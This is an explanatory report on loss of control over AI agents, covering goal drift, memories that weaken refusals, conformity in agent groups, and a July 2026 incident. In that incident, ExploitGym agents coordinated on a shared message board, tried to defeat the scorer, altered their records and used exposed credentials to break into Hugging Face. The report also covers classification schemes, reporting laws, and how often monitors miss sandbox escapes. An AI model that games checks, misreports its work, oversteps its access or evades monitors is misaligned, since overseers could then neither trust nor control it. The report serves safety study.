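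The researchers wrote those messages to push the agents off course, so this drift does not have a purely internal cause. In another setting without such pressure, the agent had to pursue profit temporarily, as a step towards its goal of cutting emissions, and switch back once the fund reached a certain size. Three of the four models drifted substantially, and drift grew with the length of the temporary phase. GPT-4o mini drifted after only 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept to its goal even after 64 steps, when its history contained more than 90,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Agents were worse at selling the shares they already held than at buying the right new ones.

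Arike and colleagues then looked for the cause of the drift. Drift was mostly much lower when they replaced the temporary phase with meaningless filler of the same length, so the length of the history does not explain it. When they kept the phase but replaced the agent's own past replies with random text, drift rose with the number of such replies. This suggests that agents copy the pattern of their earlier behaviour, although most of the correlations supporting this were not statistically significant.

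The random-text experiment also shows a limit of the drift score. An agent that only copied nonsense would make no trades and get the maximum score without pursuing any goal. A high score therefore shows that an agent has left its assigned goal, but not that it has adopted another. When the researchers asked GPT-4o mini to state its goal after a run that combined the temporary phase with pressure, the goal it stated was usually wholly or partly the temporary one. This is consistent with a real change of goal, but also with the agent describing what it read in its own record.

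Newer models resist this kind of pressure much better. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) used the same simulation and found almost no drift over 30 steps in any of the more recent models tested, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. But when these models took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted, several continued to drift. Qwen3-235B and the version of Gemini 2.5 Flash without extended reasoning made the drift worse. In a harder version, with a temporary phase of 32 steps, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the assigned goal within ten steps of taking over. Most of the others recognized the assigned goal and invested new money accordingly, but kept the old shares.

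A model's own earlier actions can have the same effect. Menon and colleagues let each model pursue profit for 15 steps and then changed the system prompt to ask for low emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, while the GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched much more reliably when it reasoned at length first.

Some of the apparent drift was ordinary inefficiency. GPT-5-mini often failed to return fully to its goal when the prompt left unclear whether its budget included the shares it already held, but consistently succeeded when the prompt made this explicit. Menon and colleagues also found that inherited drift depended heavily on the setting when they repeated their experiments in a simulated emergency room. Even so, when a more reliable model replaces another partway through a project, it may continue the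 mistakes in the record it receives.

### Memories, tools and workflows that agents build for themselves

An agent's history normally disappears when a task ends, but many agents save notes about what worked and receive the relevant ones when a similar task comes up. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) examines what can go wrong when agents improve themselves by changing the model, its memory, its tools or its workflow (the arrangement of steps the system uses to handle a task). The paper calls harmful changes of this kind misevolution.

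The experiments on the model itself changed its weights, but the experiments on memory, tools and workflow did not, and neither did the studies of goal drift. In the experiments that changed weights, models became less safe after further training on tasks they had generated or on their own failures. One agent that operates a computer lost its ability to refuse harmful instructions.

To test the effect of memory, Shao and colleagues let an agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B work through three rounds of ordinary programming problems and store the strategies it had used. They then asked it for harmful programs. Its refusal rate fell from 99.4% before it had any memories to 54.4% afterwards, and the share of requests for which it produced working harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Telling the agent to treat its memories only as references raised the refusal rate to 66.9%.

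Zhao, Zhang and colleagues tested the simpler explanation that any longer input might weaken a model's refusals. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), they gave agents memories from harmless tasks only. They also ran a control in which longer system instructions took up as much space as the memories. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that agents carried out in a web browser.

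| Model | Before | With memories | With longer instructions instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

The content of the memories, then, caused most of the decline in safety. The notes explained how to get things done but never when to stop. Retrieving more notes at a time made GPT-4o even less safe. Adding memories of refusals made the agents safer but also led them to refuse some harmless requests. *MemEvoBench* (2026) likewise reports that unsafe answers became much rarer when researchers removed an agent's accumulated memory.

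Part of the increase in harmful actions has a less worrying explanation. Zhao and colleagues tested agents on household tasks and looked at cases in which memories had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. In 18% to 39% of these cases, depending on the model, the memory had mainly taught the agent to format its commands correctly. Before that, the agent had seemed safe because it could not complete the task.

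In all these tests, someone asks for the harm, so a real case of this kind would involve misuse. Shao and colleagues simulated a customer-service agent that is a better example of an unintended aim. The agent stored its past cases together with customers' ratings. In a run of 100 rounds, its behaviour was stable until about round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. Its records included a recent case in which it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it began to treat refunds as the way to get high ratings. This is reward hacking without training, because the ratings influence later behaviour through the stored cases. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes the same mechanism, in which an agent saves highly rated episodes and retrieves them when it meets a similar case.

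Shao and colleagues also wrote 40 sets of past experiences by hand, covering sales, service, medicine and finance. In one, a medical agent's earlier patients had liked being reassured, so the agent told a patient with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply. With such memories, leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did what had scored well before instead of what the user needed in more than 60% of cases, compared with none without memories. The test shows how strongly misleading memories can affect an agent, but because the researchers wrote the memories themselves, it does not show how often agents would acquire them in ordinary use.

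Tools that agents write for themselves can preserve mistakes. Shao and colleagues gave agents 25 pairs of similar tasks, where a tool written for a harmless first task might be dangerous in the second. On average, 65.5% of runs were unsafe, either because the tool had a security flaw or because the agent reused it carelessly. For example, an agent wrote a program to remove names and phone numbers from customer records, then used it on medical data, where it left in ages and postal codes that could identify patients. A flaw like this doesn't advance any goal, so it is ordinary inefficiency, but it can recur whenever the agent reuses the stored tool.

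Changing an agent's workflow can make it refuse fewer harmful requests, even when nobody has changed the model or told it to be less careful. In one case, an automatic procedure rearranged a programming agent's steps to improve its test scores. The resulting workflow produced three answers and chose the best. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, apparently because the final step favoured the most detailed answer, and refusals contain little detail.

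### Groups that behave differently from their members

Messages from other agents can change an agent's behaviour in the same way as its own notes. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) studied a simple case in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*. They had groups of 50 copies of a model choose between two opposing opinions. At each step, they told one randomly chosen agent what all the others currently supported and asked it to choose. The agents had no memory of earlier rounds.

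Let m be the share of agents that support the first opinion minus the share that support the second, so m runs from −1 to 1. The probability that an agent chooses the first opinion closely followed

P(m) = ½ {tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}

Here β measures how strongly the agent follows the majority, and h (no longer a history) measures its own leaning towards the first opinion. The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1. In a large group, opinion settles where m = tanh[β(m + h)]. If β is large enough and h small enough, this equation has a stable solution in which the majority holds the opinion that the agents individually lean against.

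When β = 2 and h = 0.1, an agent that sees an evenly divided group chooses the first opinion 60% of the time. But the equation also has a stable solution near m = −0.93, where more than 96% of the agents support the second opinion. This majority is stable because each agent sees it and nearly always joins it. When h is raised to 0.3, that solution disappears and the group returns to the first opinion, which its members favour.

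Both patterns occurred in the experiments with Gemma 3 27B. A group that started with a large enough majority for its less favoured position on gender classification stayed there, but groups always moved back to renewable energy from fossil fuels. More than 60% of the opinion pairs tested with this model fell in the range where a group can get stuck. De Marzo and colleagues call such a state misaligned, meaning only that the group's position opposes its members' own leaning. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) cites earlier evidence that a group can develop a bias even when its individual members have none.

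Real teams of agents divide up work rather than vote on opinions. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams built from the same model. In ten consultancy tasks based on real enforcement actions by US agencies, the client wanted a business result that companies had previously obtained unlawfully. Two other tasks involved building software, such as a system that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis at the lowest cost. On average across the 12 tasks, teams achieved the business goal better than single agents but followed the model developer's published principles less closely.

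Refusals explain some of the ethical gap between single agents and teams in the consultancy tasks. A single agent could end the work by refusing, but when a team member refused, the others stopped emailing it and carried on. After Shen and colleagues excluded all refusals by Claude Opus 4.1, about 78% of the single agents' ethical advantage remained. Division of labour seems to account for much of the rest, because an agent with a narrow assignment may never consider the purpose of the whole project. The experiment shows that a team can behave less ethically than a single agent using the same model. It doesn't measure how often this happens in business, because the researchers chose tasks in which profit conflicted with ethics.

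### How agents in separate tests joined forces

The OpenAI incident of July 2026 involved far more agents, and nobody had set them up as a group. It began with ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each task gives an agent a program with a known flaw, which the agent must exploit to retrieve a hidden string called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another and from the internet.

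The agents had communicated before. In May, an agent in a training run could not access a file it needed, so it left a note for other agents in a service they all used to install software. Others found such notes and added their own, and OpenAI later concluded that training had reinforced this kind of improvised communication. In early July, the agents used the service so heavily that it failed. OpenAI's leaders had not grasped the significance of the messages when the company replaced the service and resumed testing on July 7.

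The fullest account of what followed is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), written by two employees of the evaluation organization METR and the chief scientist of Redwood Research. It describes an agent that had concluded its task was impossible. The agent noticed other agents' activity in the shared service and, late on July 8, posted a request for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. One wrote in its reasoning, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". By July 13, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

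The agents soon worked out how to calculate the flag for any task without using the flaw. They could have submitted it and received a perfect score. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and inferred that a scorer would read the record of their work and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. Most of their later effort, including much of the attack on Hugging Face, was an attempt to get past this check, which OpenAI was not running.

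On July 9, an agent took over the notes of the message board's founder. It had the same task as the founder but a much larger budget. It became the main coordinator and sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active. Some agents tried to replace the target programs with easier ones, and others looked for ways to alter their own records or learn how the scorer worked. The agents adopted rules for holding or vetoing actions, with mixed results. One agent announced a risky plan, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when nobody replied.

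The agents turned to Hugging Face because it hosts datasets, some of which contained records of similar tests. On July 10 an agent found working login credentials that their owners had left exposed online, and early the next day it obtained data from inside the company's systems. Hundreds of agents then dropped other projects to join the attack, and about 700 took part in total. According to OpenAI, they ran their own commands on 41 Hugging Face production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

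Many agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment early on July 12. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably ended these agents' runs. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day, and OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely attackers on July 20.

### Conditions and motives

The attack grew out of tasks that agents could not complete. Nearly all the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were ones that no OpenAI model had ever solved. OpenAI also found that participation varied with how much reasoning it allowed an agent to do. Agents that faced harder tasks or reasoned for longer could be more likely to use the board and join the attack. Longer reasoning didn't necessarily make them more willing to cheat, because it also gave them more time to find the board.

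Instructions seem to have strongly affected the agents' behavior. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI reran ExploitGym with the system prompt and software it uses for Codex, its programming agent. The agents' tendency to break into infrastructure outside the task fell to less than 1% of its previous level. Giving agents that prompt earlier might therefore have prevented much of the harm, though the experiment doesn't show how they would have responded to it after reading thousands of messages from other agents that were already cheating.

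Wijk and colleagues used an AI model to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack when it was busiest. The model classified 97 as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, 89 as wanting solutions or records of earlier attempts, 66 as wanting credentials or infrastructure for wider use, and 21 as wanting to help other agents. An agent could have several motives. OpenAI emphasizes the search for solutions, but Wijk and colleagues think information about the scorer mattered more, because many agents already believed that their tasks had no legitimate solution.

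The agents knew the attack was outside their task. One acknowledged this in its reasoning, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues found one agent that refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. Another avoided restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines but kept using credentials it had no right to. A third considered emailing the owner of a private dataset and asked the board for permission. Another agent vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and the third agent obeyed.

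In about 1,300 records, the investigators found between three and six cases where an agent considered telling a human what was happening. None of these agents tried to do so. Some reasoned that reporting was not their task, and others saw no easy way to report and did not look for one.

### What the investigators could and could not see

Wijk and colleagues had unusually good access, but OpenAI decided much of what they could examine. They spent six days at the company. OpenAI set the dates they could investigate, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. The scope excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training and whether it was part of a wider pattern. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from the published findings, although the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except what they noted in the text.

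OpenAI supplied the agents' records, including their full chains of thought. The investigators traced a sample of messages back to the agents that wrote them and estimated that the records covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board between July 7 and July 13. About 7% of the records contained outputs that agents had falsified. The falsifications the investigators found were all small tests, but they could not rule out subtler ones. They also could not run new experiments on the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents involved.

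Three people could not read all the material in six days, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved in the attack, for most of the analysis. It made errors, some of which they did not catch for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose record it was reading. They could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them. The counts of messages are therefore more reliable than the counts of motives. Wijk and colleagues also say that not wanting to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators influenced some of their editorial decisions, though they stand by their conclusions.

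### Whether the collective did what no member would

A group of agents might deviate even if none of them would do so alone. The experiments by Shen and colleagues come close to showing this, because teams went along with proposals that the same model refused more often when it worked alone. The incident is not an example, because individual agents were already willing to cheat. In May, four days before the first known note to other agents, an agent that could not open some linked files tried on its own to get around the block on internet access. The agent that founded the July message board was looking for ways to cheat before it contacted anyone. A single agent found the Hugging Face credentials and the first way into the company's systems, although it had started searching in response to a request posted on the board.

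The evidence better supports a weaker claim, that the group did things its members had little reason to do alone. Agents repeatedly ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks but would give the others information. Some set up scripts to report on the scorer after they had submitted their answers, when they could no longer use what they learned. Coordinators sent recruiters to find agents with little budget left. One agent with a very large budget hesitated to end its run for such an experiment. It gave in after others urged it to go ahead, reasoning that its own chances might already be close to zero. Another agent weighed a similar risk and removed its script before submitting.

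This cooperation may still have come from the individual agents' policies. OpenAI had trained its models to work with other agents through an official collaboration tool, and the research model's training specifically targeted persistence and teamwork. If many such agents face the same obstacle and can talk to one another, they may cooperate on cheating without the group having any aim of its own.

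Conformity of the kind that De Marzo and colleagues measured probably didn't start the rush to attack Hugging Face. Only about 20% of the agents on the board were taking part when one of them confirmed that the way in worked. If the agents had just been following the majority, most of them would have stayed out. Instead, participation rose above 90% after the attack became more useful. Once most of the board was involved, conformity may have drawn in later arrivals, but the growing supply of tools and credentials may have done so too.

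To separate these causes, researchers could run the same agents on the same tasks with no message board, a board full of cheating, and a board on which earlier agents had behaved properly. The incident can't replace that comparison because only a small minority of the agents OpenAI launched used the board. Those agents were mostly stuck on impossible tasks, so they were probably more inclined to cheat than the rest.

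The collective's behaviour as a whole was deviation. When one method failed, the agents tried others, and they kept working towards passing scores on tasks they had not solved, a result that nobody at OpenAI wanted. The effort also outlasted the agents that had begun it, because they left notes, tools and credentials for others to use. On July 19, agents running a different internal OpenAI model found material that earlier agents had left in the shared service and used it to regain administrator access.

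## How these failures are classified

Some schemes for classifying loss of control grade events by how much harm they did, and others sort them by cause, by warning sign or by the point at which control failed. The same incident can therefore get a mild label under one scheme and an alarming one under another, even when everyone agrees on the facts.

### Severity and trigger

Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research grade events by severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, both by stopping the AI system from doing more and by halting what it has already set in motion. The lowest degree, "Deviation", covers events that cause some harm or inconvenience and are fairly easy to contain. Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain. Strict loss of control is permanent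 and as severe as an event can be, such as human extinction.

Stix and colleagues set the line between "Deviation" and Bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion of damage. They took the figure from a 2011 US government assessment, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion, and adjusted it for inflation. The same assessment used a threshold of $100 million for earthquakes, floods and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure. An AI system's attack on a power grid that did $500 million of damage could therefore meet the government's test for a national-level event and still count as "Deviation".

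Stix and colleagues also searched 130 works to see what people mean by loss of control. They found 40 scenarios, of which 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic damage. Eight of these were Bounded, four were Strict, and none were Deviations, so they concluded that "Deviation" should not count as loss of control. This is weak evidence, because people who write scenarios about losing control of AI have little reason to describe a minor one. Stix and colleagues also used the same estimate of economic damage for both axes of their graph, so the graph has no place for an event that does little damage but is very hard to stop.

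They sort the triggers of loss of control separately, into misalignment and pure malfunction. Their example of a pure malfunction is from early GPT models, which responded to a question about a very rare string of characters by explaining the word "distribute". This division is similar to the one between deviation and ordinary inefficiency. It is independent of the three degrees, since a pure malfunction could cause a catastrophe and an agent with a persistent unintended aim might never go beyond "Deviation".

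### Warning signs

The Institute for Security and Technology adapted its scheme from military intelligence. During the Cold War, analysts listed in advance the signs that would precede a threat such as a missile launch, and then watched for them. The institute's report of February 2026 lists seven such indicators for AI:

- scheming, or covertly pursuing a misaligned goal while appearing aligned
- manipulation, such as exploiting vulnerable users or weak oversight
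- deception, or systematically creating false beliefs in people
- self-preservation, or avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement
- unauthorized resource acquisition
- goal misgeneralization
- drift in the model or its behaviour.

A documented case of an indicator is called an indication. Indications determine the warning level, which runs from a baseline of 0 up to 5.

| Level | Evidence that can justify it |
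|---|---|
| 0 | No indications |
| 1 | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings on the same indicator |
| 3 | A consistent pattern of incidents in real use, or two or more indicators in one system |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
| 5 | Control mechanisms fundamentally compromised, with corrective measures failing |

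The levels combine how common a behaviour has become with how serious a particular case is, and the two can differ. For example, a single case might involve three indicators and do measurable harm even if nothing like it has happened anywhere else.

### Overreach and deception

*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, which accompanies METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, covers only incidents in which an agent acted clearly against its user's intention. This rule is meant to exclude ordinary errors. METR then scores each incident for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope, and for deception, meaning what it did to avoid detection or hide its actions.

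Each axis has four tiers, based on how much oversight people would have needed to catch or stop the agent. The lowest tier covers agents that stay within the bounds of the task, and the highest covers agents that resist an active investigation or a shutdown attempt. Claude Opus 4.7 then placed each incident within its tier, scoring overreach by how hard the same actions would have been for a person and deception by how hard the deception would have been to discover reliably.

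Of the 44 incidents, 25 involved both overreach and deception, and in five the agent's deception could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled monitors or erased evidence from its logs, so METR thinks routine monitoring could have caught all the incidents.

These numbers are not rates. METR chose 18 of the incidents because they seemed especially interesting, out of more than 100 solutions in its own tests that it had judged to be cheating. Another 21 came from Anthropic's published reports on its models, which probably reflects how much Anthropic discloses more than how its models compare with others. Seven of those 21 involved misconduct by Opus 4.7, which also helped to score them.

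### Where the control loop fails

Barrett and colleagues classify failures by where they occur in the system meant to keep control. They use System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method from safety-critical industries that treats an accident as a failure to keep a system within its safety limits. An analyst first names the losses to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them. The analyst then draws the control loop, looks for unsafe control actions, and traces their causes.

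A control action here is something the controller does, such as shutting an agent down. It can be unsafe in four ways: the controller fails to take it when necessary, takes it when unnecessary, takes it at the wrong time, or stops it too soon or too late. Barrett and colleagues look for the causes in four places.

- The control algorithm is the rule by which people decide when to act. It fails if an agent works faster than they can respond, or if a company depends on the agent too much to switch it off.
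- The process model is people's understanding of the system. It fails if they are wrong about the agent's goals, or if they overestimate or underestimate its abilities.
- The controlled process includes the AI system itself. It fails if the system pursues its own goals and obeys commands only when they don't interfere.
- Actuators and sensors carry commands to the system and information back. They fail if, for example, an agent tampers with the authentication check so that a genuine command appears to come from an impostor.

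This method is useful to operators because they can apply it without deciding whether the agent had the wrong aim. A company has a faulty process model if it gives a weak agent a job beyond its ability or if it trusts a deceptive agent. The drawback is that the method puts these two very different agents in the same category. Barrett and colleagues also cover only a simple loop during operation and leave out interactions among agents.

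### What multiplying the factors implies

Huang and colleagues score models rather than incidents, by multiplying the three factors described earlier: motive, capability and evasion. They measure 13 aspects of these factors. Five aspects make up the motive score M: curiosity, self-preservation, power-seeking, bias in favour of AI, and sycophancy (seeking approval at the expense of truth or safety). Three make up the capability score C: autonomy, hacking, and knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Five make up the evasion score E: situational awareness, sandbagging, deception, persuasion and sabotage. Every aspect gets a score from 0 to 1, each factor is the average of its aspects, and

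risk score = M × C × E

Some invented scores show how this works.

| Model | M | C | E | Risk score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.168 |
| A, after training halves its motive score | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.084 |
| A, after training halves its evasion score | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.084 |
| B, a capable but careless model | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.0045 |

Halving any factor halves the risk score, so developers can work on whichever factor is easiest to change. Huang and colleagues tested this on Qwen3.5-27B. Training that targeted the model's worst motives reduced its average failure rate in simulated cases from 0.32 to 0.25. The rate fell to 0.22 when they also told the monitoring model which forms of evasion to expect.

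The real models scored between 0.06 and 0.17. These scores look reassuringly low partly because each is a product of fractions. A model with 0.55 on every factor would score only 0.17. Averaging within a factor can also hide an extreme trait. A model that scored 1 for sabotage and 0 for the other four evasion aspects would have the same evasion score as one that scored 0.2 on all five.

Multiplying the three factors suits failures that require all of them, but not failures that can happen without a wrong motive. Model B's score is less than a thirtieth of model A's, yet B could wipe a company's database by mistake if its permissions allowed it. Huang and colleagues could answer that their score measures loss of control, which they distinguish from mere failure. Counting accidents as possible loss of control would require a separate term, such as the chance of a serious mistake multiplied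 by the extent of the agent's permissions and the chance that nobody steps in. If these values were 0.1, 0.9 and 0.5 for B, the product would be 0.045, ten times its original score.

The motive score doesn't measure only wrong aims either. One of the two curiosity tasks measures how often a model asks a clarifying question when a request is ambiguous. An agent that asked whether "unused accounts" included those of staff on parental leave would get a worse score than one that guessed. Situational awareness raises the evasion score even if the model never acts on it. The models averaged 0.71 on situational awareness, but only 0.21 on sabotage and 0.18 on sandbagging.

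### One incident under every scheme

The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 shows how much the schemes can differ. In the table below, only the warning level is a published grading of the attack. The other entries apply each scheme's criteria to what OpenAI and the outside investigators reported.

| Scheme | Classification of the attack |
|---|---|
| Stix and colleagues, degree | "Deviation", unless the damage reached about $1.4 billion |
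| Stix and colleagues, trigger | Misalignment |
| Institute for Security and Technology | Level 2, though its criteria could support a higher level |
| METR | High overreach, with deception that varied between agents |
| Barrett and colleagues | Failures in the controlled process, the sensors and OpenAI's process model |
| Huang and colleagues | No score, because they did not test the models involved |

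The classifications differ most on severity. OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident monitor that does not represent the organization's official views, calls the attack a malfunction that disrupted critical infrastructure. Under the Apollo scheme, the attack would fall into the mildest category, "deviation", and have the opposite trigger. That category seems right for the known damage but less so for persistence, since the attack lasted for days and agents running another model later used material that the first agents had left behind.

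The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) grades the attack Level 2 and identifies two indicators in it, unauthorized resource acquisition and goal misgeneralization. Under the institute's table, two indicators in one system can justify Level 3. The article also assigns Level 2 to an incident during AISI's tests, in which an agent used fake identities to press a software maintainer to accept malicious code. It finds three indicators in that incident, and three in one case can justify Level 4. The table joins its conditions with "and/or", so careful readers could assign different levels to the same incident.

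The label "goal misgeneralization" is also doubtful. The article applies it because the model was "hyperfocused" on solving the test. But OpenAI had found that earlier training rewarded similar cheating, and many of the agents were trying to get past a scorer, so reward hacking is a better description. The institute's list has no separate indicator for reward hacking and includes such behaviour under goal misgeneralization.

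The framework of Huang and colleagues has a different problem, because it treats escaping notice largely as an ability of the model. According to the article on the July attack, nobody was monitoring the agents in real time, so they could continue for days without being especially good at evasion. The relevant factor was the chance that anyone would notice, which depends on the operator as well as the model.

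The control-loop analysis describes this failure best. OpenAI restarted its tests on July 7 without understanding the messages its agents had been leaving for one another. In Barrett and colleagues' terms, the company had a faulty process model and failed to take a necessary control action. But their scheme does not cover the cooperation among hundreds of agents that made the attack so large.

### When an ordinary error gets the label

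Common Dreams quotes a critic who thinks that terms such as "rogue" and "loss of human control" keep people from distinguishing autonomy from a faulty reward function. That distinction doesn't settle how to classify the attack, because a faulty reward is one way a system can come to pursue something unintended. The broader complaint, that lists of indicators turn ordinary errors into signs of lost control, is stronger.

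The clearest example is in the Institute for Security and Technology's February report, which classifies insecure AI-generated code as goal misgeneralization. The report cites research that found security flaws in about 12% of more than 7,700 AI-generated files. But a model with limited ability would also produce such flaws, particularly if it had learned from public code that contained them. To show that a model had learned the wrong goal, researchers would need evidence that it could write secure code and was competently pursuing something else.

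Several of the listed signs are just as imprecise. The report treats worse performance in new contexts as a sign of goal misgeneralization, but an agent that has lost an ability also performs worse. It treats missing reasoning text as a sign of scheming, but a logging fault would leave the same gap.

The indicators also overlap. In 2025 a coding agent deleted a live database despite explicit instructions to change nothing, created more than 4,000 fake user records, and falsely said that the deletion could not be reversed. The report classifies the concealment as both deception and self-preservation, and its definition of scheming could cover it too. A single act can therefore count as several indicators, although the warning table treats several indicators as evidence of a more serious problem. Stix and colleagues cite the same deletion as an example of "Deviation", which they do not count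 as loss of control.

One defence of such lists is that early warning means accepting some false alarms, because people need to notice a problem before they can prove it. A false alarm does little harm if someone then checks for simpler explanations, but more if it counts directly towards a warning level that governments and companies are supposed to act on.

### What developers must assess and report

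The EU Code of Practice treats loss of control as a systemic risk, which the companies it covers must assess and mitigate. Stix and colleagues argue that this duty does not extend to "Deviation", because such small events could hardly have the required effect on the EU market. Even if they are right, a company might need to examine small events as evidence when it assesses the risk, since some cases of "Deviation" may, as Stix and colleagues say, be early warnings of much worse events.

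California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks. In its analysis of the bill, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described the catastrophic risks developers must address as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Developers must also report critical safety incidents, which include some cases of loss of control, to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days.

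Mission Local reports that Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at that office, told a hearing on August 10 that the July attack "did not meet the threshold". The Institute for Law & AI calls it "far from clear" whether the breach triggered reporting duties under SB 53 or similar laws in New York and Illinois. It argues that incident reports are valuable because companies know far more about the technology than governments do. By that reasoning, a threshold based on actual harm excludes some of the most useful reports, since an attack that did limited damage can still reveal a lot about what agents can do and tend to do. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, OpenAI itself disclosed the attack and has since asked California for stricter rules.

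## How these failures are detected

Developers can report only the incidents they notice, and in 2026 they noticed several of them weeks or months late. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with what AI systems can do.

Developers may detect an incident late because they kept no record of it, because nobody read the record, or because staff read it and drew the wrong conclusion. Collecting more data helps developers notice incidents, but it can also make misinterpretation more likely by giving staff more to read.

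AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines a system's monitorability as how well people can tell from its actions, outputs and other available evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. Developers leave much of this checking to monitors, which are programs (often AI models) that look for signs of trouble in an agent's reasoning or actions.

### Network and computing records

Servers routinely record connections, logins, account changes and the use of computing power. Investigators can use these records to learn what happened on a machine without relying on the agent's own description, but they can learn much less about why it happened. For example, a port sweep, which scans a network for services that accept connections, looks the same whether the agent was following orders, had misread its task or was looking for a way to cheat.

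Before its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI had received several signals of this kind.

| Date | Signal | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Agents went on misusing the shared service in June |
| June 27 | A security tool detected a port sweep | Responders traced it to ExploitGym and found the message board, but on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
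| July 4–5 | The shared service failed, and a monitoring system raised an alert | Responders found signs of administrator-level tampering and rebuilt the service; testing resumed on July 7 |
| July 16–17 | Hugging Face announced a security incident | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether the incident affected OpenAI's data |
| July 19 | A security tool detected unusual account activity | Responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later |
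| July 20 | OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored | The companies compared findings, and OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible |

The first three signals came before the attack, so OpenAI's early problem was mainly interpreting them. On June 27 the responders had most of the important facts. A port sweep is unsurprising in a test of hacking ability, and people trained to look for intruders may have been reassured to find that it came from one of their own tests. In early July they treated the tampering as a security fault and repaired it, which did not change the agents' tendency to look for such faults.

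OpenAI says its next alert after testing resumed came on July 19, six days after Hugging Face had locked the agents out. Nothing in the alert pointed to Hugging Face. The two companies discovered the connection only when they compared evidence. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials that OpenAI found, and its investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server.

On June 27 the test continued because nobody was convinced that it had to stop. OpenAI has since changed how it responds to alerts. It now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor picks up concerning activity. If the teams it pages can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

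### Recorded actions

A record of an agent's commands and outputs is more informative than a server log because it connects each event to a task, so a reviewer can compare what the agent did with what the task allowed. OpenAI's Codex has an optional mode in which a second model makes this comparison before any action that requires elevated permissions. When OpenAI tested the second model on records of the incident in preliminary experiments, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every record tested.

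Such records are useful only if agents cannot rewrite them. Some of OpenAI's agents tried to erase or alter the record of their work to mislead the automatic grader, but no attempt OpenAI observed changed the logs its graders and monitors read.

Comparing actions with the task is harder when the task has no clear limits. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it available. No prompt specified which systems the models were allowed to attack. Because the exercise called for attacks, a reviewer reading the record of actions would have to notice that the targets were real to detect the failure.

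A monitor that reads only actions can also miss things that a skilled agent does. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes tests in which AISI asked models to leave a simulated sandbox, an isolated computing environment, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, gives the figures. In the least protected version, Claude Mythos 5.2 got out without setting off an alert in 45% of the runs in which it tried. The figure was below 15% for earlier models and 32% for the most recent model tested, whose developer AISI did not name.

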